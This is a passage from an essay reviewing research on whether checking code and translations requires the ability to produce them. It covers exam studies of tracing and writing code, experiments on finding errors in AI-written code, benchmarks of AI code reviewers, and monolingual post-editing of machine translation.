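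The patterns the pigeons had learned still helped them when familiar slides were altered, but they were less accurate until they trained with feedback. After the birds had learned one set of slides, Levenson and colleagues showed them the same slides as heavily compressed image files. Accuracy fell from 94% to 79%, and to 73% with still more compression. After 15 days of training with feedback on the compressed images, it rose to 92% and 90% respectively.

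If people are similar, an experienced checker would start with a partial advantage on AI work and could regain the rest with practice, but would need to practice again as the models and their errors change. A test could give the same reviewers human and AI work with equally serious errors and compare d′ for the two, before and after training with feedback. It would also have to hide which work came from AI, because automation bias could make reviewers catch fewer errors in AI work even if their hunches were sound.

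## Reading code and writing code as separate skills

Reading and writing code are easier to separate than checking and making a diagnosis, and programming courses test both skills. Researchers who study beginners have mostly proposed that they become good at reading code before they can write it. This would conflict with premise 2, which implies that people can learn to judge code only by writing it.

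### Three skills and one loop

First programming courses often test three skills. *Tracing* means working out by hand what code does with a particular input. *Explaining* means stating the code's purpose in plain English. *Writing* means producing code that fits a description. This loop can illustrate all three:

```
x = 0
for n in numbers:
    if n > x:
        x = n
print(x)
```

To trace the program with the list [3, 8, 5], a student follows x from 0 to 3 and then to 8. It stays at 8 because 5 is smaller, so the program prints 8. To explain the loop, the student says that it prints the largest number in the list. A line-by-line account ("it sets x to 0, then looks at each number") usually earns less credit, because a student can give one without understanding what the lines are for. In a writing question, the student is told to "print the largest number in the list" and has to write the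 code.

Checking code takes more than the ability to explain or trace it. For [−4, −2] the loop prints 0, which isn't in the list. A student who answered "it prints the largest number" would probably get full marks for explaining the loop but would have missed the bug. Tracing would reveal the bug only if the student thought to try a list with no positive numbers.

### The exam that suggested an order

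In *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008) analysed the exam papers of 38 students who had just finished a first semester of Java. On average, the students earned only 32% of the marks for tracing a Java version of the loop above.

Students who traced loops well also tended to write code well. Tracing scores accounted for 39% of the variance in writing scores (a measure of how much the scores differ between students), and explaining scores accounted for 31%. Together they accounted for 46% rather than the sum of 70%, because some of what they predict is the same. Tracing added 15 percentage points to what explaining could predict, explaining added 7 to what tracing could predict, and either could predict the remaining 24. Later papers often report the 15% and 7% as what each skill predicts alone, which leaves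 out the 24 points they share.

Lopez and colleagues drew a diagram from these results, with basic knowledge at the bottom, tracing and explaining in the middle, and writing at the top. They put writing at the top because it was the score they had chosen to predict, and they warned that the arrows were not evidence of causation. Many readers still took the diagram as the order in which people learn.

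The same exam had some questions that were closer to checking. Students earned 66% of the marks for finding syntax errors in a page of code. When told that some code occasionally crashed and asked why, they earned 25%, compared with 37% for writing a short program.

### Two replications

*Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills* (Lister, Fidge and Teague, 2009) studied 146 students who had learned Python. The students traced three pieces of code, explained four and wrote a program to find the items that occur exactly twice in a list.

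| Pieces of code traced correctly | Students | Share who wrote a good program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86 | 65% |
| 2 | 38 | 53% |
| 1 | 18 | 11% |
| 0 | 4 | 0% |

About 30 of the 86 students who traced everything correctly couldn't write a good program. Few students had the opposite pattern, but one wrote well despite doing badly at both tracing and explaining. Lister and colleagues therefore argued that most students need a minimal ability to trace and explain before they can write systematically, but that all three skills then develop together rather than in a strict order.

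The other replication, *A Closer Look at Tracing, Explaining and Code Writing Skills* by Venables, Tan and Lister, had only 32 students. Tracing and explaining accounted for 66% of the variance in writing. Students who did badly at tracing rarely wrote well, but among those who traced well, the tracing score predicted writing ability much less strongly. Tracing looks necessary for writing code but not sufficient.

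The results also depended heavily on the questions. One asked students to explain three lines that swap the values of two variables, and another asked about a longer piece of code that prints the largest of three numbers. Half of the students got the lowest score on the swap question. A single explaining question could account for 19% to 46% of the variance in a single writing task, depending on which question and task the researchers compared.

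### The dispute over second-course students

Brian Harrington and Nick Cheng reported in 2018 that students no longer tended to be better at tracing code than at writing it by the time they took a data structures course, which usually follows the introductory ones. They gave each half of the class a different exam, and the code that one half had to trace was a correct answer to the other half's writing question. Students whose tracing and writing scores differed were as likely to do better at writing as at tracing.

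Pelchen, Mathieson and Lister, in *On the Evidence for a Learning Hierarchy in Data Structures Exams*, replied that such results come from questions of mismatched difficulty. They also pointed out that half of Harrington and Cheng's marks for "tracing" were really for explaining. Their own evidence came from an exam that 278 students took. One tracing question was hard because it used recursion, in which a function calls itself. Pelchen and colleagues compared it with two explaining questions:

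| Explaining question | Traced correctly but explained wrongly | Explained correctly but traced wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (does a list run in descending order?) | 70 | 13 |
| Easy (add up a list) | 25 | 76 |

Tracing seems to come before explaining when the explaining question is hard, and after it when the question is easy. Pelchen and colleagues conclude that researchers need tracing and explaining questions of suitably matched difficulty. They anticipate the objection that this requirement makes the order a tautology, since it would be found only in data that confirm it, but they call that view severe.

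The objection seems stronger than they allow. In each row, the difference between the two counts equals the difference between the numbers of students who got each question right. The comparison therefore shows which question was easier, but it can't show which skill comes first without an independent measure of difficulty. The exam also had no writing questions, so it can't settle whether tracing comes before writing.

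### Six hundred students and 151 diagrams

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022) reported the largest replication in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*. They calculated that Lopez and colleagues would have needed 1,131 students, not 38, to rule out a rival diagram with just one arrow missing. Their own data came from four exams in a Python course for students in non-technical subjects, with 674 students in the first exam and 612 in the last.

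Fowler and colleagues used structural equation modelling, which treats a skill as a hidden quantity that several exam questions measure imperfectly. The method tests how well a diagram of arrows between skills reproduces the pattern in the scores. They included tracing code, explaining it, writing it and putting shuffled lines of it in order. They fitted every diagram that connected these four skills, including 151 in which writing did not predict any other skill.

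A simplified version of the 2008 diagram ranked 112th, 9th, 18th and 125th out of those 151 on the four exams. The best-fitting diagrams varied by exam. Some differed from the original by only one arrow, but others fitted equally well. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer the proposed order, though it doesn't show that the order is wrong.

A correlation of 0.6 between tracing and writing scores would be equally consistent with tracing improving writing, writing improving tracing, or hours of study improving both. Testing more students wouldn't show which explanation is right. Fowler and colleagues concluded that exam scores from a single moment show correlations, not which skill must come first. To find that out, they suggest randomly assigning students to learn the skills in different orders.

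Pradhan Newar, Fowler and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Hierarchies with Conviction*, tried to get the direction from exam scores after all. They used a measure called conviction:

conviction(A ⇒ B) = P(A) × P(not B) / P(A and not B)

Here P(A) is the share of students who have skill A. If hardly anyone has A without B, the conviction from A to B is high, and B may be a prerequisite for A. In the paper's example, 50 of 100 students have A, 65 have B, and five have A without B. The conviction is higher from A to B (0.175/0.05 = 3.5) than from B to A (0.325/0.20 = 1.625), so B counts as the prerequisite.

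By this measure, tracing comes before both writing and explaining. Writing also comes before explaining if the cut-off for having a skill is the mean score, but not if it is the median. If writing does come before explaining, that would give premise 2 some support, since explaining is the closest of the three skills to checking.

But conviction has the same weakness as Pelchen and colleagues' comparison. For any two positively correlated skills, the one that more students have will always appear to be the prerequisite. In the example, reversing the direction adds 0.15, the difference between the shares of students who have each skill, to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Adding the same amount to both parts of a fraction greater than 1 brings it closer to 1. Writing may also have looked easier than explaining because students got several attempts at writing questions, with instant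 feedback, but only one attempt at explaining. Pradhan Newar and colleagues say that their result is not a recommendation about what to teach first.

### Readers who cannot yet write

The 30 or so students who could trace code but not write it are more informative about premise 2 than any of the diagrams, because they show that beginners can learn to read short programs before they can write comparable ones. Jarett Malouf was in a similar position after more than a decade of experience. He could have taught someone the solution to a coding test but couldn't write it.

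However, all of these students also wrote code in their courses. Lister and colleagues point out that people who write a program inspect it to see whether it does what they intended, and trace it when it doesn't. Writing code is therefore practice in reading it, and the exams can't show how well the students would have read code without that practice.

Reading and writing code may also draw on the same knowledge. *A theory of instruction for introductory programming skills* (Xie, Loksa and colleagues, 2019) describes reusable patterns of code called templates. The loop above uses a template that any programmer knows, keeping the best value found so far and replacing it when a better one turns up. Someone who knows this template can recognise it in another person's code and use it in their own. If most of the skill is knowledge of templates, premise 2 is true only if people can't learn them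 by reading.

### Training one skill and measuring the other

Teaching experiments can test whether practice in reading code improves writing, which exam scores can't settle. *A study of the influence of code-tracing problems on code-writing skills* (Kumar, 2013) tested students' code writing before and after they practised tracing. According to Fowler and colleagues, the students did significantly better on the second test, specifically in using correct syntax. This suggests that practice in reading carries over to writing, at least for the details of a language. But *Comprehension First* (Nelson, Xie and Ko, 2017) mentions another experiment, in which a computer tutor gave students writing exercises. Adding exercises in working out what code does didn't improve their writing.

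For premise 2, the more important question is how well people learn to read code without writing it. Nelson and colleagues built a tutor that teaches only reading, so the learner never writes or edits code. It steps through a program one small operation at a time, highlighting the code responsible and showing what changes in the computer's memory. Occasionally it hides a value and has the learner fill it in.

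The researchers randomly assigned students who were starting a programming course to this tutor or to a tutorial from Codecademy, a website that teaches mainly through code-writing exercises. Both groups worked for four hours and 20 minutes, and took a 27-question test of programming knowledge before and after.

| Group | Students | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 18 | 6.61 | 10.5 | 3.89 |
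| Mainly writing | 19 | 8.26 | 10.68 | 2.42 |

The difference in gains was not statistically significant. The reading group also started lower, so some of its larger gain may be due to chance. The reading group tended to do better on tracing questions, while the writing group did better on some code-completion questions. On the course's midterm exam, which included writing, the groups averaged 77% and 76%.

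The result counts against a strong version of premise 2, since students who practised only reading seem to have learned about as much as those who practised writing. But with only 37 students, the study could easily have missed a real advantage for either method. By the midterm, both groups were also taking a course that taught through writing, so their similar marks don't show that reading alone is enough to learn to write.

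Xie and colleagues tested a course that teaches reading and writing skills one at a time instead of together. Students completed more exercises and made fewer errors, but the study had only nine students, and because they practised both skills, it can't separate the effects of each. Some teachers have adopted the reading-first order anyway, and the Raspberry Pi Foundation's guide for teachers, *Code tracing* (2023), advises that novices should be competent at tracing before they can confidently write their own programs.

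### From ten lines to a codebase

All of this evidence concerns beginners and very short programs. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) cites estimates that understanding existing code takes 52% to 70% of the time developers spend maintaining and extending software. It also reports that novices tend to work up from individual lines, while experienced developers more often start from the overall structure and look for familiar patterns. The experienced developers' approach is hard to use on a ten-line exam question, which has hardly any structure.

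Exam questions also leave out much of what a reviewer has to know. For instance, nobody could have found the LOG_WARNING fault by tracing the program as it stood, because the fault would matter only after a later change. Writing and maintaining software may teach people to expect such problems, even if it adds little to their ability to follow a loop. And the exams mostly test whether people can work out what code does, while a reviewer has to decide whether it does the right thing. Experiments with planted bugs measure that more directly.

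AI makes reading code a larger part of programming, but much of the recent research on reading code is about how AI can explain it rather than how people can learn to read it unaided. Qiao and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of AI code explanations, published between 2022 and 2024. They found that the explanations were often inaccurate or unclear, though newer models may well do better. They also mention research in which an AI assistant helped people finish complex programming tasks much faster without improving their understanding of the code.

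## Who finds the bugs in AI-written code

Researchers measure how well people notice wrong code by planting errors in it or having people review code with known flaws. Few of these experiments include anyone who has never programmed, so they can't test premise 2 directly. But they do show which parts of a programmer's background are associated with finding errors, and how much having written the code helps a reviewer.

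### Own code, AI code and unseen code

Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig ran the experiment in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* with 35 students, academics and professional developers who knew at least some Java. Each participant wrote one short piece of code unaided, made another with an AI chat and read only the description of a third. The tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, turn percentages into grades and calculate invoices. Participants revised their code if it failed the researchers' tests.

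The researchers then planted errors by hand, for instance by adding one to a number or reversing a condition. Participants, who had not known about this beforehand, had to find the errors without any other tools.

| Code | Errors found | Estimated time per error | Finds that participants put down to memory | Markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 59.3% | 2.4% |
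| Made with AI | 80% | 41.6 seconds | 34.3% | 3.4% |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | – | 12.7% |

Excluding the errors they recognised from memory, people found roughly 76% of the errors in their own code, 72% in the code they had made with AI and 67% in the unseen code. The comparison is rough, because the lines people remember may also be the ones they understood best. But it suggests that memory accounts for more than half of the gap between own and unseen code, and remembering one program doesn't help people check the next.

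Five participants gave another reason, which was that they knew where to look because they had made mistakes while writing the code. This kind of knowledge might carry over to other people's programs, as premise 2 requires, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

Participants who rated their own coding ability one point higher on a five-point scale took about 37% less time per error, but each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time. The analysis compares people who gave themselves the same rating, and a developer who chooses a 4 after fifteen years may be less able than one who chooses it after two, so the second result doesn't mean that experience makes people worse.

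Using the AI chat cut participants' programming time by about ten minutes but added about 30 seconds to their search for errors, and they found fewer of them. People who kept most of the AI's code and copied the task description into their prompts tended to find errors more slowly.

The tasks were tiny, and several participants expected the differences to grow with the size of the program. The AI chat ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model that is now well behind the best. Oertel and colleagues think a stronger model could reduce people's understanding by leaving them less to correct, or improve it by writing code closer to what they expect. The unseen code also contained five errors instead of four, so the figures for it aren't exactly comparable with the others.

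### Experience and security flaws

Security flaws are harder to catch, because a program can have one and still do everything its users ask. In 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws. Nobody found all seven, and more experience did not reliably make a reviewer more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of them were probably just more willing to flag things.

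In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed code that did not check its input properly. They noticed the flaw much more often when the code showed a familiar way to attack it. Without one, many missed the flaw even after the researchers prompted them. How often people reviewed code and how much they thought about security when writing it also mattered. Since the same people did both, it is hard to tell which practice taught them more.

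Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, who named a lack of security training and knowledge as their main obstacle in code review. Lack of attention to security is another obstacle, since Braz and colleagues found that just telling reviewers to look for security problems made a large difference.

Early experiments with AI assistants gave mixed results. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Perry and colleagues found that 47 students and professionals wrote less secure code with AI, and that those with security experience trusted the AI's output less. Sandoval and colleagues studied 58 students and found little difference in security between code written with and without AI. Asare and colleagues found that AI use was associated with more secure code on harder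 problems. The models in these experiments are long out of date.

Jost and colleagues then ran a larger experiment of their own with 159 developers, most of them freelancers. Each built a small web application with user accounts, using either no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security and scored the 138 working submissions from 0 to 5.

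The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Developers with more years of programming wrote somewhat more secure code. The paper gives two different figures for this effect, but both are less than half a point for about five more years of programming. People with security training or experience did no better than people without it. In every group, at least 93% of the submissions had the same security flaw, which lets a malicious website send requests in a logged-in user's name.

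This experiment measured the code people handed in, not the errors they caught. The experienced developers may have been better at checking Gemini's code or just better at writing their own, and the analysis doesn't separate the two. Several did say they used their experience to verify what Gemini wrote. By contrast, one participant admitted to being "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations to know" whether its code was insecure.

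*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which professional engineers programmed with AI. Only two engineers caught a security flaw that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw at once that the AI's code took the user's identity from the request instead of the login session, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were any more security concerns, and the AI mentioned a kind of attack the engineer hadn't thought of. The remaining 12 either didn't review for security or were satisfied with flawed code.

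The second engineer overcame a gap in knowledge by asking a question that requires no programming skill. But someone still has to think of the question and judge the answer.

Years of programming experience seem to be a poor predictor of who will find a security flaw. Knowing that kind of flaw and deliberately looking for it probably matter more. This is only weak evidence against premise 2, because even the least experienced people in these studies could program. If Ryle is right that a critic needs only modest mastery, they may all have had enough.

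### Understanding code after AI has written it

A developer who directs an AI agent is also the first to review its code, and may understand that code less well than code they wrote by hand. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a browser version of tic-tac-toe with modified rules and a five-by-five board. Some used an agent that edited their files directly. Others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered up to 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the parts shown in each question, and afterwards added features with help from only the chatbot.

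The students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They had little advantage in adding features, even though they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent were worse at adding features.

The questions partly tested memory. For example, one type asked which of two equivalent snippets was in the student's code, which a reviewer could simply look up. The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was the type that asked how the website would behave if a given piece of code changed. That is probably the closest to reviewing, so the overall gap may exaggerate how much worse these students would be at checking their code.

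Students who had scored higher on an earlier web programming quiz understood their code better, whichever tool they used. But with the agent, weaker students' code was about as accurate as stronger students'. An employer who sees only the finished program therefore can't tell which of its developers could check it.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar application of 3,818 lines, first without GitHub's Copilot assistant and then with it. With Copilot, the students passed an average of 7.2 tests instead of 4.2, but their score on a comprehension test fell from 52% to 48%. That small drop could be due to chance. However, the students already knew the application by the time they used Copilot, which should have raised their second score, so Copilot may have harmed their understanding by more than four percentage points.

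The eight students who understood the most switched from writing code to looking it over 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. Accepting a suggestion from Copilot counted as writing. The eight spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's responses, and the other seven spent 24%.

If inspecting code helps people understand it, developers could recover much of what they lose by not writing it. But the first group also spent about twice as much of its time writing code, and students who already understand a program may find it easier to see what to inspect. To test whether inspection itself helps, an experiment would have to assign some people to inspect the code and others not to.

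### How much AI reviewers find

AI can also do the reviewing. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 real changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Half of the bugs were caught before the project accepted the change, and the rest came to light only afterwards. Nobody told the AI that there was a bug, and it got credit only if one of its top five comments identified the bug.

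The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people on these projects had caught in time and 64.2% of the known bugs they had missed. The 79.6% doesn't show that AI is worse than people at finding the first kind, because that group includes only bugs that somebody caught, and a different human reviewer might have missed many of them. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

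AI reviewers are also improving quickly. The best one scored 71.9% overall in July 2026, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February, scored 47.7%. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) found a similar trend with security flaws in code that GPT models had written for real developers. AI models detected and repaired roughly 50% of these flaws in October 2024 and around 75–80% in September 2025.

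AI has an advantage in finding bugs that take a long time to work out. One developer in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) gave the example of a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. The developer said that a person with three minutes for a review will never find one, but an AI probably would.

The AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from one large company's private code. Finding the bugs there more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. In some other cases, the AI relied on a misleading code comment or description of the change. The AI also had more trouble with large changes that mixed several kinds of work.

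However, Yang and colleagues measured the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate. An AI reviewer that names the real bug and makes four mistaken comments gets the same credit as one that names only the bug. A person reading the five comments still has to work out which one is right.

### Is the flaw real?

Security scanners, which search code for known patterns of weakness, have long created this kind of work. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tests two popular scanners on code samples already known to be secure or insecure. Only 65% of Semgrep's reports and 61% of CodeQL's matched the correct label.

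False bug reports can do a lot of damage when AI makes them easy to produce. Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used data-transfer tool curl, ended its bug bounty programme after six years because AI-generated reports were taking up too much of the maintainers' time. According to Michels and colleagues, Stenberg also said that skilled people using AI had found deep flaws in curl that no earlier tool had. People who use AI to look for bugs can do much of the sorting themselves before they submit a report, but only if they can tell a real flaw from a false one.

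The skill needed to check a bug report depends on what comes with it. If an AI reviewer supplies a test that makes the program fail, someone who can't read the code may be able to confirm the bug by running the test. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, though, the AI reviewers spent most of their effort reading and searching. The best one ran code in only 9.7% of its steps, so in many of its comments it probably argued that a bug existed without demonstrating it. A company with few skilled reviewers could ask for a failing test with every report, although some faults, such as bad design, don't make any test fail.

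An AI's review comments can also change where people look. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to different parts of the code. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they didn't save any time. Newer AI reviewers may make better suggestions, but a person who starts with the AI's list could still overlook problems it leaves out.

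A company also can't simply let AI fix whatever AI reports. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) built a system in which one model wrote code, another looked for weaknesses and the first repaired them. Scanners then found 42% fewer problems, or 57% fewer when the first model was also given the scanners' reports. But depending on the model and set-up, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced at least one new kind of problem. Some of these were probably false alarms, since scanners make mistakes, so somebody again has to decide which ones are real.

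### Was the change wanted?

Reviewers can't detect some bugs from the code alone. In experiments reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a leap-year rule that ignored centuries, in every run. When the bugs depended on unstated conventions of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100% across functions and models.

One function estimated a rate between two known rates using the wrong method for its field. Halfway between 2% and 4%, one common method gives 3% and another gives about 2.83%. Either could be right, and nothing in the code shows which one the users need. In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the calculation correct. A programmer from another field would probably have missed the error too, but someone who works with such rates might spot it from the output without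 reading any code.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) mentions a survey in which 34 practitioners and researchers named misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases as the hardest bugs in AI code to diagnose, and syntax errors as the easiest. To recognise a misunderstanding, the reviewer has to know what the person who asked for the code meant.

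*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes human reviewers shifting their attention towards design and intent. AI makes this shift possible but also complicates it, because developers often take less responsibility for code they submit that AI wrote. Developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the number of changes, perhaps partly because deciding whether a change makes sense takes about as long as before.

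Often the only person who reviews an AI-written change is the developer who prompted the AI. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in a sample of public projects, the share of accepted AI-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. But for 40.1% of the AI-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had invoked the AI. The corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5%.

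That developer knows better than anyone what the change was for. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people found more errors in code they had made with AI than in code they had never seen. But if the request rested on a mistaken assumption, the developer will probably repeat that assumption when reading the result. A colleague who knows the project might question the assumption, and would need to understand what the software is for more than how to write it.

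## Correcting machine translation without being able to translate

Translation allows a better test of premise 2 than the experiments on code, in which almost every participant could program. People have corrected machine translations, or "post-edited" them, for decades. Post-editors range from professional translators to people who can't read the original. Researchers can give the same machine draft to several of these groups and have someone who reads both languages judge the results.

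The parts of production skill are also easier to separate in translation than in programming. A good translator knows both languages, understands the subject and has practice translating. Many people know both languages and the subject but have never translated for a living. If premise 2 is right, they should be worse at correcting translations than people who have.

### A mistake that leaves perfect English

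Researchers judge translations on fluency, which is how well the text reads in its own language, and adequacy, which is how fully it conveys the source's meaning. Suppose a German leaflet says "Nehmen Sie dieses Medikament nicht mit Milch ein" ("Do not take this medicine with milk"). The machine drops "nicht" and produces "Take this medicine with milk." The English is fluent, so a corrector who reads no German can't see the error in it, however carefully they read.

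A monolingual corrector can read the finished translation but not the source text, which is the specification it has to meet. The accountant with the payroll program had the opposite problem, being able to read the specification but not the program.

Subject knowledge sometimes makes up for not knowing the source language. A pharmacist with no German would query the sentence if the medicine was tetracycline, because milk interferes with its absorption. Anyone who has had a few German lessons knows the word "nicht", so spotting this error takes much less skill than translating the leaflet.

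### Correctors who can't read the source

*Enabling Monolingual Translators* (Koehn, 2010) had ten students correct machine translations of Arabic and Chinese news stories without knowing either language. *Machine Translation and Monolingual Postediting* (Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) had eight people correct machine translations of 3,003 Russian sentences. None of them spoke Russian, though one had taken two semesters of it years earlier. *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage* (Schwartz, 2014) had one person correct a machine translation of a French scientific article. That person knew no French but was an expert in the article's subject.

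| Translated into English from | Correctors | Share judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 10 students | 28% |
| Arabic | 10 students | 35% |
| Russian | 8 people | 64% |
| French | 1 subject expert | 84% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the texts, translation systems and judges all differed. Koehn's standard was especially strict, and professional translations met it for only 61% of the Arabic sentences and 66% of the Chinese. The Russian figure is probably too high, because some of the test sentences had been translated into Russian from English. The correctors got 71% of those right, compared with 57% of the sentences originally written in Russian.

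Individuals also differed a lot. On the Arabic stories, three of Koehn's students did about as well as the weakest professional. But the students had little chance of correcting mistranslated names. The machine turned a spokesman called Johndroe into "Strong zhuo", and one student changed this to "Qiang Zhuo".

Professionals made mistakes too. One wrote that 243 centimetres of rain had fallen on Mumbai in two days, when the correct figure was 243 millimetres. A reader who knew no Chinese could have questioned this, since nearly two and a half metres of rain in two days is hardly believable.

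Other experiments had the same people correct texts with and without the source. In *Community-based post-editing of machine-translated content* (Mitchell, Roturier and O'Brien, 2013), eight users of a support forum for Norton security software corrected German and French machine translations of English posts. The German speakers improved the fluency of 67% of segments without the English and 70% with it. The gap was wider for adequacy, at 43% and 56%. The French speakers improved adequacy about equally often without the English (67%) and with it (64%), perhaps because they knew the software better or benefited less from the English, though it is hard to tell with four people per language.

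In *Monolingual post-editing* (Nitzke, 2016), 12 professional translators and 12 translation students each translated short English texts into German, corrected machine translations with the English in front of them, and corrected others without it.

| Task | Surface errors per text | Errors of content per text |
|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | 1.47 | 0.61 |
| Correcting with the source | 1.56 | 0.30 |
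| Correcting without the source | 1.30 | 2.23 |

One English text said that Sudan's government included a minister charged with crimes against humanity. Someone correcting the machine translation without seeing the source wrote a fluent German sentence saying that the government had been invited to a ministerial meeting about human rights violations.

Everyone in this experiment had at least some training in translation, but it didn't help much without the source text, where more experienced translators made no fewer content errors. Monolingual correctors therefore seem to fail mainly because they lack the information in the source, which practice in translating can't supply.

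### When subject knowledge is enough

Schwartz's expert did far better than the other monolingual correctors. The expert marked 209 of the article's 241 segments as needing no help from a French speaker, and a bilingual judge found 202 of those fully correct. The 84% in the table above is those 202 as a share of all 241 segments.

Four of the other seven had only minor faults. One of the more serious faults was an omission. In the French, current techniques produce translations of ever-increasing quality, but the expert's English version left out the translations and kept only that the techniques "continue to improve". The English sentence is fluent and probably true, so knowing the field gave the expert no reason to doubt it.

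This was one person with one article, and French is much closer to English than Chinese is. The expert also had drafts from three different systems, so an error in one could show up as a disagreement with the others. But Koehn's results suggest the same thing. His students came close to the professionals on some political stories and did badly on medicine and sport, where they probably knew less about the subject.

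The most useful result for an organisation may be that the expert mostly knew when to ask for help. An organisation could have a subject expert correct most of a document and pass the doubtful sentences to a translator. It would still have to accept a few errors like the omission, which the expert was confident about.

### Knowing two languages and practising translation

The comparison that bears most directly on premise 2 is between translators and other people who know both languages. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had both groups correct French translations of research abstracts about language technology. Sixteen were researchers in that field. The other four were translators and linguists, including students and teachers of translation. These are the results for the 24 machine translations that both groups corrected:

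| What happened | Researchers | Translators and linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a machine error | 255 | 194 |
| Changed a machine error but left it wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left a machine error alone | 68 | 131 |
| Changed correct text harmlessly | 99 | 49 |
| Changed correct text for the worse | 33 | 26 |

The researchers corrected 72% of the machine's errors and the translators 54%. But the researchers also made 132 changes to text that was already correct, compared with 75 for the translators. The researchers may have corrected more errors partly because they were more willing to change things. Minder and colleagues point out that people trained in post-editing learn to make only necessary changes.

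The researchers also had the advantage of remembering what they had meant, because the experimenters encouraged them to correct abstracts of their own papers. The other group had only four people, so one careless corrector could make a large difference. All of the most severe errors in that group's work came from a single text.

The paper concludes that the translators stayed closer to the meaning of the source, because errors of meaning made up a smaller share of their remaining errors. But the translators had more errors overall, so they may not have made fewer errors of meaning.

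Even with these problems, nothing in the study suggests that people need practice in translating to correct a translation well. But the study doesn't refute Ryle, who requires only modest mastery of the work. A French researcher who reads English papers all day could probably translate an abstract passably. Nearly anyone who knows both languages well can translate a little, so it is hard to find subjects for a test of Ryle's claim.

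Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested a broader public of 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Visitors saw Spanish messages with English translations, some of them wrong. They judged whether each translation seemed correct and picked the picture that matched the message. In one example, the Spanish for "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" was mistranslated as "Write letters and signs of many languages", which matched the wrong picture.

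Only the 36 people who reported high proficiency in Spanish noticed errors of meaning. The 353 with some Spanish noticed clumsy English, and the 63 with none didn't reliably notice either kind of problem. So a few lessons may be enough to recognise "nicht", but people who know a little of a language seem to miss many errors in practice. The study didn't compare translators with other fluent speakers, but its participants were museum visitors, who are unlikely to be mostly translators.

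Students and professionals are harder to compare. Nitzke found no effect of experience on errors, but only in the task without the source text, where nobody could use their experience properly. According to Koehn, earlier research found that less qualified translators gain disproportionately in speed and quality from machine help. That would narrow the gap between novices and professionals, but it wouldn't show that novices are equally good at noticing errors. *Investigating post-editing*, a study of English–Greek translation, notes a lack of research comparing different kinds of post-editor.

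### Fluent errors from newer systems

The machine drafts in the older experiments often had obvious errors. Newer systems write much better, but a monolingual corrector may still find most of their mistakes. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) had four professional translators mark errors in Portuguese translations from 2024, first without the English and a week later with it. Picinini and Castilho classed 325 of the 333 errors, or 98%, as detectable from the Portuguese alone. For example, one system used three different words for the Great Wall of China, including the word for the wall of a room.

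Six of the eight hidden errors were major, though. In one, a steep mountain ridge became an "incredible" one. In another, the translation left out a sentence telling customers that they need an account to bid in an auction. If a better system removed the 325 visible errors but kept these eight, a monolingual corrector would go from catching 98% of the errors to none. The 98% may also be too high for ordinary readers, because translators marked the errors, and they can often guess the English phrase behind an odd Portuguese one.

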